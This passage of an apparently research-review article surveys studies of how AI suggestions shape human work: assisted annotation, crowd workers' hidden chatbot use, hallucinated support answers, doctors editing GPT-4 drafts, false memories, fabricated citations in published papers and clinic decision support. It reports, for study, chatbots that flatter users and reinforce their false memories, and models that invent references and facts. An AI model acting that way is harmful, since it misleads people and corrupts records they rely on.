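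Annotators don't always accept a model's labels. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) describes work on FrameNet, a project that labels the situation a word evokes and the roles of the people and things in it. Annotators rejected about 20% of the automatic labels, accepted only 7% unchanged, and edited the rest. Their final labels resembled both the automatic ones and those that people produced alone. Annotators may have more reasons to change detailed labels like these than to change a simple choice of topic.

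It is hard to say whether suggestions make subjective labels worse. Unaided annotators can overlook a label in a list of 20, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, found that language models could help find cases that human annotators had missed. The unaided annotators may therefore have missed some of the 15 extra quotes about "Basing decisions on data". But the assisted labels are no longer an independent record of how people read the quotes.

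Xu, Liu and colleagues propose a way to separate a model's mistakes from real ambiguity in labels on an ordered scale, such as essay grades. A new pair of people labels a sample using the same instructions as the model. If the people are one grade away from the reference answer in 20% of cases and the model is in 30%, the method attributes 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%, of the model's errors of that size to ambiguity. This split is somewhat arbitrary, because if the people and the model were both one grade away in 20% of cases, the method would still attribute half of those model errors to the model, even though the model did as well as the people.

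### Testing and training models on assisted labels

Researchers often test models against human labels, but if people made those labels with a model's help, that model can look much better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the annotators also chose) and recall (the share of the annotators' labels that the model also chose). A perfect score is 1.

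GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when their labels were compared with those of people who had worked alone. Both scored 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen the same model's suggestions. The models' labels were identical in the two tests, and the scores rose because people had copied the models. GPT-4's score on a label about trust and relationships with community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Its precision rose for the same reason in Choi and colleagues' experiment with experts, from 44.0% to 71.4%.

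In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels but went back to showing them for another 160 texts. Because the annotators could see the model's labels, their agreement doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same labels on their own.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which people edited a model's suggested ratings of how relevant documents were to a search query. The study found no obvious benefit over letting the model do all the rating. If people mostly approve the model's suggestions, a team that pays for human judgement may get little of it.

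Labels made with a model's help can also distort research that doesn't test AI. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random labelling errors tend to weaken the patterns in data, while systematic errors can push results in one direction. Suppose that 30% of one group's texts and 10% of another's express distrust of doctors. If annotators get a random tenth of the labels wrong, they will record 34% and 18%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 16. Now suppose instead that annotators accept every label a model suggests, and that the model's only error is to mark a fifth of the second group's other texts as expressing distrust. They will record 30% and 28%, and the gap will shrink to 2 points.

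The evidence about training is less direct, because none of these experiments trained a model on the data people produced. In the IBM experiment, about 7% of all responses contained hallucinated text, but half of the suggestions were hallucinated by design. If a model hallucinated one suggestion in ten and workers used hallucinated text at the same rate, 1.3% of the training examples would contain it. The real share could be higher, since people may check less carefully when errors are rare. The damage those examples would do to the finished model is unknown.

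Some teams now design their labelling process to reduce the model's influence. Gao and colleagues, who built a dataset for the language-learning company Duolingo, had annotators judge each text before anyone considered the model's answer. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), reviewers see two conflicting model outputs instead of a single suggestion. The conflict gives them a reason to think about the choice, but both outputs could be wrong.

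### Crowd workers who use models without permission

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would see a model's output. But many datasets come from crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online and can consult a chatbot without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers about this chatbot use, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen responses generated by a language model.

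That figure doesn't measure how common the practice is. A researcher who noticed one suspicious answer counts the same as one who found hundreds, and some of the other 56 may have received such answers without noticing. The survey probably also attracted people who were already worried about the problem. Velutharambath and colleagues cite separate research in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowd-work site, admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

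Researchers mostly relied on weak clues to identify such answers. Twenty-eight of the 44 mentioned a writing style that seemed typical of AI, and the same number mentioned unusually fast completion. Only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool, and five used detection software, which is unreliable. A worker who pastes in a model's answer and edits it lightly may leave no clue.

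Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. Most of the 31 had warned workers not to use AI or included questions to check that workers were paying attention. About a third had disabled copying and pasting. Ten had expected the problem but done nothing, and half of those said they did not know what to do.

Of the 44 researchers, 25 excluded suspicious answers when they found them, 12 kept them with a label, and 6 kept them without any special treatment. Like assisted labels, these answers can end up in model evaluations and training data. Among the 100 researchers with experience of such projects, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate models' output and 38 had used them to produce training data.

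In their comments, researchers worried more about invalid results and uniform answers than about false statements. A model's answer to a question about someone's own life can be fluent and plausible but still false as a report of that person's experience, and researchers have no reference answer to check it against.

Secret use of chatbots could also affect experiments that compare people with and without AI. Schroeder and colleagues recruited all their annotators on Prolific, including the group meant to work without help. If some of that group consulted a chatbot, their labels would probably have moved closer to GPT-4's, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided annotators. The suggestions' real effect would then be larger than the measured effect.

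## Whether wrong text affects users who do not adopt it

In the IBM experiment on support answers, workers rejected most of the hallucinated suggestions, but their answers were still much worse than those written with accurate suggestions. Ashktorab and colleagues don't report how much of this loss came from answers that contained the false text. They also don't calculate a limit on that amount, but one can be calculated from their averages.

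Answers averaged 4.34 out of 6 with a hallucinated suggestion and 5.77 with an accurate one. Raters found AI text in 13.3% of the answers written with a hallucinated suggestion. The other 86.7% averaged at most 4.34 ÷ 0.867, or about 5.0, and would have averaged that much only if every answer with AI text scored zero. Answers without AI text therefore averaged at least three-quarters of a point less than answers written with accurate suggestions, and they account for at least 46% of the 1.43-point drop.

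A score of zero is an extreme assumption, since some workers who copied the false text also added the right rule. If the answers with the false text averaged 3, the others averaged about 4.5 and account for about three-quarters of the loss. The raters may have missed some adoption, but adoption would explain the whole loss only if about 34 answers contained the false text, rather than the 18 they found, and all 34 scored zero.

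### Three explanations for the remaining loss

The wrong text may have changed answers that did not include it. For example, a worker who spends several minutes disproving a claim about credit cards might forget to tell the customer how to book the hotel. A false suggestion could also make a worker answer the wrong question, or leave them too unsure to give a full reply.

The second explanation is that these workers only missed out on help. An accurate suggestion was a nearly finished answer, and workers almost always used it. Someone who rejected a hallucinated suggestion had to write an answer from the document, as they would have without AI.

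The third is that the tasks were harder, because the hallucinated suggestions always appeared on the same four.

All three explanations predict the two averages that Ashktorab and colleagues found, and all three could be partly true. The study had no group without AI and no task with both kinds of suggestion, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations.

Eleven workers wrote drafts before they saw the AI's answer. Scoring those drafts would show which tasks were harder. Comparing each draft with the worker's final answer would show whether workers who rejected the false text still made their answers worse.

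### Adoption that leaves no obvious trace

Any claim about people who did not adopt wrong text depends on identifying them correctly. The IBM interface had a button for copying the AI's suggestion, and the researchers recorded when workers pressed it. They compared this record with the raters' judgements for all 272 answers:

| | Worker pressed the copy button | Worker did not press it |
| --- | --- | --- |
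| Raters found AI text in the answer | 97 | 45 |
| Raters found no AI text | 10 | 120 |

Counting button presses would have missed 45 (32%) of the 142 answers that used AI text, and would have included ten in which the raters found no AI text. Most of the 45 must have used accurate suggestions, since only about 18 answers in total used hallucinated text.

Counting presses of the copy button can miss false claims that workers reword, as one worker's answers show. A customer had asked about health benefits after retiring and then joining another company. The worker first wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information." The AI's suggestion falsely said that the customer had to sign up with the new employer or risk losing benefits, depending on income. The worker then repeated this claim to the customer in slightly different words, without pressing the copy button. This switch from declining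 to answering fits the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people with AI advice almost stopped declining questions. Without the saved draft, a reader might have assumed that the worker had misread the document.

A piece of writing can also resemble an AI suggestion that its writer never used, because people writing about the same document often choose the same words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, therefore included writers who never saw the AI's suggestion. They had 47 participants write two pieces about a short story by O. Henry and compared every piece with the same AI text, whether or not its writer had seen it. The pieces by writers who had not seen it show how much overlap to expect without exposure to the AI text.

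In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, people who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that was closer to it in wording and sentiment. The higher average similarity could come from a few people who copied a lot or from many who absorbed a little, so it does not establish that the AI influenced people who copied nothing. Welzel and Vincent checked that the suggestions were accurate, so their experiment is useful mainly as a method for studying wrong ones.

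*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating influence from copying. The researchers analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media's effect on society while a model that favoured one side suggested how to continue. Topics the model raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. In interviews with 19 other writers, people said they felt in full control and did not notice the AI's influence.

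Bhat and colleagues argue that suggestions interrupt writers before they have finished forming their own ideas, so they start to judge and develop the AI's ideas instead. But the model based its suggestions on what each writer had already typed, so someone about to discuss loneliness may have prompted a suggestion about loneliness. That would produce part of the same pattern even if the suggestion had no influence. The suggestions were also one-sided opinions, which may affect writers more than a false fact they have recognised as false.

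### Doctors' replies to patients

An older study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), compared replies that doctors wrote alone with replies they edited from a model's draft. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston answered messages from fictional cancer patients. They first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4 until the text was acceptable to send.

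The replies doctors wrote alone averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited replies averaged 160. Two other doctors sorted the content into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The edited replies did not differ detectably in content from the drafts (p = 0.81), but they differed clearly from the replies doctors wrote alone (p < 0.0001). Doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

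Most of this is adoption, since the doctors kept nearly all of the draft. But a draft can also affect a reply by leaving something out. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination. A doctor who edits such a draft may omit an instruction they would have included without it, and the reply would contain no false sentence to reveal the omission.

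It isn't clear that the edited replies were worse. Chen and colleagues had no reference answers, and the longer replies contained more patient education. The doctors also had different goals in the two stages, deciding what to say in one and making a draft acceptable in the other. They judged that 7.1% of the drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, mostly because GPT-4's output was wrong about how urgent the problem was. The comparison of content combines these drafts with the acceptable ones, so it can't show whether a doctor who corrected a dangerous draft still sent a worse reply than they would have written alone.

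### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

If reading an AI's answer interferes with people's own thinking, they should do worse when they see it before forming a view. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this by giving 70 American doctors up to six written cases each. Some doctors saw a diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 first. Others answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could revise their answers.

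Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. In the experiments on skin disease, order also had no detectable effect on final accuracy.

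These results are weak evidence that wrong text is harmless to people who reject it. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped, and could even explain why the doctors who saw the AI's output first chose better diagnoses and next steps.

The doctors who saw the AI second answered both before and after seeing it. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). Eleven of the 12 fell by one point out of four. The trial doesn't show whether these doctors adopted a mistake from the AI or made their answers worse in some other way.

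Whether the doctor or the AI answered first also affected what the AI wrote. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Doctors who answer first may therefore see their own mistakes repeated as apparent confirmation. Differences between the two orders also reflect changes in the AI's text, as well as in the doctor's thinking.

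### Text that people know is misleading

People often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with text from a language model.

In the second experiment, 620 Americans read about trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Most read an article with deliberately misleading arguments written by ChatGPT, including invented experts and statistics. A control group read only a short neutral introduction. Some of those who read the article then read a correction, which stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and summarised the main criticisms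 of the theory. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements, for example that lower taxes on the rich help all of society.

People who read the correction agreed with these statements less than people who did not, but still more than the control group. The published test statistics imply that about 57% of the article's effect remained after the correction. Among people who had also been warned beforehand that AI tends to fabricate evidence, about 24% remained, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The article was about as persuasive when the researchers said a person had written it, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on trust in AI.

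This is the clearest experimental evidence that wrong model text can affect people after they learn it is wrong. It differs from the IBM case in important ways. Some readers may not have believed the correction, in which case they had not rejected the article. The correction also criticised the theory in general terms without answering each argument. Finally, the experiment measured opinions about economic policy, which have no reference answer.

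Spearing and colleagues cite a theory that corrections work better when they give people a new explanation to replace the false one. If that is right, IBM workers should have been well protected when the document contained the correct rule. They would have been less protected on the question about the length of maternity leave, because the document did not answer it and so gave them nothing to replace the false number.

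### Errors that continue after the AI is gone

Researchers can also look for influence by taking the AI away. Any errors people then make cannot come from copying a suggestion on the screen, though they may come from following earlier suggestions.

A general fall in performance does not by itself show that wrong text caused lasting harm. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that people may do worse without an AI simply because they have lost a useful tool. Even when they do worse than people who never had the tool, there are other possible explanations. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who lost access to an AI did worse on arithmetic and reading problems, and gave up more often, than people who had never used it. The AI had improved their performance while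 they had it, so a lack of practice may explain the difference. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people became worse at telling true from false information on their own over four weeks of sessions with an AI, even though the AI had helped them tell the two apart.

A better test is whether people repeat the AI's particular mistake. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found in three experiments that people do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) ran a version of this test with a no-AI baseline.

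In the third experiment of the 2026 paper, 243 people diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples for two of the three groups. It was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells and always right about the others, including those with 40%. The AI was then switched off for another 25 samples. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong:

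| Group | 60% dark, AI on | 60% dark, AI off | 40% dark, AI off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI, no warning about errors | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| Had the AI and a warning | 32% | 15% | 8% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% | 13% |

People who had used the AI without a warning were later wrong four times as often as people who never had it, but only on the kind of sample the AI had mislabelled. If they had lost skill or stopped trying, they should have made more errors on both kinds of sample. People who had used the AI with a warning also made more errors than people who never had it, though that difference could be due to chance.

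People may have learned to require more dark cells before they called a sample dark. That would increase their errors on samples with 60% dark cells and reduce them on samples with 40%, as in the table. It would also explain why people who had used the AI were more likely to put samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the category that its mistakes favoured. Copying cannot explain that result, because the AI had never labelled such samples.

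Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe similar evidence from medical trainees, who repeated an AI's systematic error when they later worked alone. The trainees also did slightly better on cases where the AI had been right.

These experiments show that an effect can persist after people stop using the AI, but they don't isolate people who rejected its mistakes. The averages include participants who followed the wrong labels and may simply have kept applying them. A more direct test would be whether people who rejected all ten wrong labels later made more errors than the group without AI. The AI also gave one-word labels and made the same mistake every time. A chatbot that invents a different fact in each conversation gives its users no pattern to learn, although one that repeats a common misconception might.

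### False memories after a conversation

Memory offers another way to look for effects that outlast a conversation. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Some participants then answered 25 questions about it, five of which assumed something false. One mentioned the place where the robbers left their car, although they had arrived on foot. The table shows how many of the five false details people later remembered as real:

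| Questions came from | Immediately | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| A written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| A chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| A chatbot running on a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the language model's questions lasted a week. The gap between the group the model questioned and the control group shrank from about 26 points to 16 because the control group's memories got worse.

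Chan and colleagues told the model to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. When someone accepted that there had been a car, the chatbot praised them and added details. The experiment therefore mainly tests how a chatbot strengthens a mistake that a person has already accepted, and it provides little evidence about people who answer that there was no car. The written survey also doubled the rate of false memories without any AI, so part of the effect comes from the misleading questions.

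Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, used a chatbot that slipped false information into a discussion of an article. Among 180 participants, those who talked to it had more false memories than those who read a misleading summary. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who talked to the chatbot were also less confident in their accurate memories.

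A false claim can influence people who do not adopt it by lowering their confidence in a correct memory. That could make a witness hesitate or an annotator leave out a true detail. But the experiment tested memory only immediately afterwards, and Chan and colleagues found no such drop in confidence. Their chatbot may have kept confidence up by agreeing with people's answers, right or wrong.

### An experiment that could settle the question

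Besides randomising correct and wrong suggestions on every task, an improved IBM experiment would sometimes show workers no suggestion. The explanations for the lower scores would then predict different results on the same tasks:

| Explanation | Expected scores |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong text makes people's work worse | Lower with a wrong suggestion than with none |
| People only miss out on help | Equal with a wrong suggestion and with none, higher with a correct one |
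| The original tasks were harder | Low on those tasks whichever suggestion people see |

The researchers would also ask half of the workers to write a draft before seeing any suggestion, and would save both the draft and the final answer. Only half should do this because writing a draft may itself change how people use the AI. Workers who get no suggestion should have the same chance to revise.

Judges would then look for specific false claims in the answers without knowing which suggestion, if any, a worker had seen. Some workers who saw no suggestion would make the same false claims on their own, and how often they did so would show how much apparent adoption is coincidence. Separate judges should score quality, so that spotting a claim from the AI doesn't make them stricter about the rest of the answer.

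Even then, comparing people who rejected the wrong text with everyone who had no suggestion would be unfair, because people who reject false claims are probably more careful than average. They could do as well as the no-suggestion group and still have done worse than they would have without the wrong text. The saved drafts would help with this. Researchers could also score only the parts of the answer that the wrong suggestion did not mention. If a suggestion gave a false rule about payment, for instance, they could check whether workers still explained how to book and whom to contact. Lower scores on those points across the whole group, with nobody excluded, would show harm that adopting the false rule could not directly explain.

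The spread of scores in the IBM study suggests that such an experiment could usually detect a difference of 0.4 points between wrong suggestions and no suggestions with about 65 workers, each doing three tasks per condition. It would need more workers to give separate results for those who wrote drafts and those who did not.

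## Observed cases: published papers, court filings, clinical records and workplace surveys

Published papers, court filings and patient records contain errors that arose in real work, where a career, a lawsuit or someone's health was at stake. In experiments, participants know they are being studied, and researchers usually choose which errors participants see. But observed cases rarely come with a baseline, because nobody knows what the same author or doctor would have written without a model. Often nobody can prove that a model caused an error either, since people also make mistakes and commit fraud without AI.

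The best-studied errors are references to papers that don't exist, because researchers can count them. They can look up each cited paper in large databases that list most existing papers, whereas judging whether a paragraph is accurate may take an expert an hour.

### How researchers find invented references

The large studies all use software to search databases for the cited titles. A search can fail even when the reference is real, because the software misread it, the author misspelled the title, or the databases lack the work.

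İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, shows how much this matters. İlter checked 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI and classed 17% as "phantoms", meaning that the searches found no good match. But İlter attributes 78.5% of these phantoms to text that the software garbled when it read the PDF files. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled no known work. A later version of the paper has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

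The records that researchers check references against can also be wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers where the listed authors didn't match the publisher's data. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. For their final count, they searched by hand for 464 suspect references and confirmed that 30 were fabricated, including one to a nonexistent large replication study of novice programmers' mistakes.

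Ready-made checking tools produce many false alarms too. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 71 sound references and 33 with problems. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 problem references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. If it performed equally well on 10,000 references, 39 of them invented, it would catch about 38 of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

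Someone therefore has to check the flagged references by hand, or estimate how many are false alarms. Hand checking is slow. For *GhostCite* (2026), a study of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, sixteen trained assistants spent about a month reviewing the references the software had flagged.

### Three large counts

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a count of fabricated references in biomedical papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University examined almost 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, software checked each reference that carried an identifier (a code that leads to one paper's database record) against that record. If the two clearly differed, the software searched four databases for the cited title. The team recorded a fabrication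 if the title appeared in none of them, and an ordinary error if it appeared under another identifier.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

The system's precision was 91%, so about nine in every hundred references it called fabricated were real. A constant rate of false alarms can't explain the increase. The team found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and about 57 in early 2026. Even if every 2023 case was a false alarm, subtracting the same rate from the 2026 figure would leave about 53 per 10,000. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed.

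Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from four archives: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (biomedical journals). The share with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. They treat the earlier share as the normal rate of false alarms and count only the excess as hallucinated. If, for example, 10 references in every 1,000 had no match in 2021 and 13 had none in 2025, they would attribute three in every 1,000 to hallucination without identifying which three.

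By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random tenth of recent papers.

The estimate would be too high if ordinary false alarms had also become more common, perhaps because authors now cite more works that databases lack or because databases don't yet include the newest papers. The method also misses some fabricated references, which lowers the estimate. It accepts a real title with invented authors, and it can accept a non-existent paper if several other papers already cite it.

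Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used software to screen all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. The software flagged 2,950 papers. They checked the flagged references by hand and confirmed an invented reference in 295 papers. The share of papers with a confirmed invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, it was 3.7%.

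Papers with several flagged references were much more likely to have a real problem than papers with only one. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a problem in about 5% of the papers with one flagged reference, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more.

### Why the rates differ

| | Topaz's team in *The Lancet* | Zhao and colleagues | Sakai and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
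| References checked | Those with an identifier, in biomedical papers | All those with a readable title, in four archives | Those that mention arXiv or related conferences |
| What counts as invented | The title is in no database and the identifier doesn't fit | Growth in unmatched titles since 2022 | A hand search finds no such paper, or two or more key details are wrong |
| Unit | Papers with at least one | Share of all references | Papers with at least one |
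| Latest rate | 0.36% (early 2026) | 0.21% to 1.91% (August 2025) | 2.59% (2025) |

The rates are hard to compare, if only because one is per reference and the other is per paper, and a paper has dozens of references. PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample average about 51 references. If 0.27% of references were invented, 10,000 such papers would contain nearly 1,400 invented references. That is about 27 times the 51 invented references per 10,000 papers that Topaz's team found at the end of 2025 in a large part of the same archive.

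The rule about identifiers probably explains much of that gap. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so Topaz's team could find an invented reference only if it carried a false one, such as one belonging to an unrelated paper. Their software skipped about 28 million references without identifiers, and many of the invented ones may be among them. Zhao and colleagues counted every reference whose title they couldn't find, unless they had another explanation, so their count would include many more invented references and perhaps some real works. The true number is probably between the two figures, but it could fall outside them.

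Rates of fabrication also differ by field. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science and social science, where researchers also seem to use models more for writing. The language-technology conferences are in computer science, and Denny and colleagues found a similar rate at a large computing-education conference, where 2.3% of the 2026 papers had a confirmed fabrication.

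### Whether a model was the source

Timing is the main evidence that models caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues and Topaz's team both found that the sharp rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team point out that papers written with early chatbots would have reached journals around then, after the usual delay of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But arXiv papers appear without that delay, and their rate also rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause was newer tools that search the web and assemble references for the user.

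Language models can invent sources even when they can search the web for real ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems with web search and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. Two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for simpler systems. All ten systems are older than the current models.

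Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated references in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of language models, with a correlation of 0.44. The same pattern held for individual papers. Both results support their explanation, though authors who use models heavily might also be less careful in other ways.

Topaz's team names paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible cause. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers that contained 15 fabricated references. A paper mill might also use a language model, but then the invented reference would be part of a fraud rather than an honest author's failure to check.

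Authors who never used a model can also end up citing an invented reference. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent ACL 2024 paper listed in Google Scholar and then cited in at least two papers. An author could have copied the entry from the search results in good faith. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries are becoming more common, which also makes future checks against Google Scholar less reliable.

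In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models invent references. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of their responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time and invented 21.3% of the references it did supply.

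These rates are far above the fraction of a percent found in published reference lists. The difference may arise because authors take few references from models, discard most of the invented ones, or use tools with web search. Without knowing how many references came from models, researchers can't calculate how many false ones authors caught.

The experiment also tested whether the models would repeat known fabrications. Fifty of the passages had contained an invented reference when published, but the models almost always invented a different one. A published fabrication is therefore unlikely to match what a model produces later, even if a model invented it.

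### How many pass existing checks

Zhao and colleagues obtained data on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of all hallucinated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The moderators weren't systematically checking reference lists, so this figure reflects ordinary screening, not a failed attempt to catch fabrications.

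Peer review seems to remove few of the remaining hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The comparison covers only papers that journals accepted, so it excludes any papers with invented references that reviewers rejected. Some of the references may also be real works missing from the databases, which authors would have had no reason to remove.

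Journals rarely correct fake citations after publication. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit by Topaz's team. Some conferences now check references before publication. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL's final checks in 2026 found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

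### What invented references reveal about the rest of a paper

If a model invented a reference that appears in a finished paper, the user clearly adopted the model's output, and searching for the reference's title would usually have exposed the error. The paper's results may still be correct. Sakai and colleagues argue that the papers they identified merited acceptance at the conferences for their substance, and that their authors should be able to correct them without punishment.

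Among the affected biomedical papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. But in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team could check were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. A reader who trusted that paper would greatly overestimate how much research supported it.

Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. This matters because doctors and writers of treatment guidelines often rely on reviews instead of reading every study. Columbia Nursing reports that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews.

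Invented references also distort the record of authorship when they credit real researchers with papers they didn't write. Real researchers named in hallucinated references on arXiv had published about 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references. Models seem to attach famous names to invented papers.

Less experienced authors cited more invented references. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained them had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than similar authors whose papers did not. Less experienced authors may know the literature less well and so notice fewer invented references, or they may use models more.

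These counts cover only the most visible kind of error. Zhao and colleagues expect that citing real papers for claims they don't support is more common and much harder to detect. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that trained readers often miss this kind of error too. None of these studies compares the overall quality of papers written with and without a model, so they can't show whether using one made the work worse.

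### Model advice in Kenyan clinics

Patient records can come closer to providing a baseline if a clinician writes down a plan before seeing a model's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines such records from 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, treat most of the patients there. They could enter their notes, press a button for advice from GPT-4o, and then change the notes or keep them. They used the tool in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024.

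A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations:

| What the reviewers found | Consultations |
| --- | --- |
| The clinician changed the notes after the advice | 552 (38%) |
| The first notes contained a safety risk | 547 (37%) |
| The advice led the clinician to remove a risk fully | 67 |
| The advice led the clinician to reduce a risk partly | 51 |
| The advice included something potentially harmful | 115 (8%) |
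| The final notes fully reflected the harmful advice | 25 |
| The final notes partly reflected it | 42 |

The advice helped to remove or reduce a risk in 118 consultations, while potentially harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but its detailed results show that some were only reduced. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had been harmed by the advice.

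Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on helpful advice (22%). The comparison is not entirely fair, because a clinician had to change the notes to benefit from good advice, but bad advice could count as adopted even if the clinician changed nothing. When the team re-examined the most serious cases, many turned out to be omissions, in which the model failed to correct a mistake rather than causing one. For example, it endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen.

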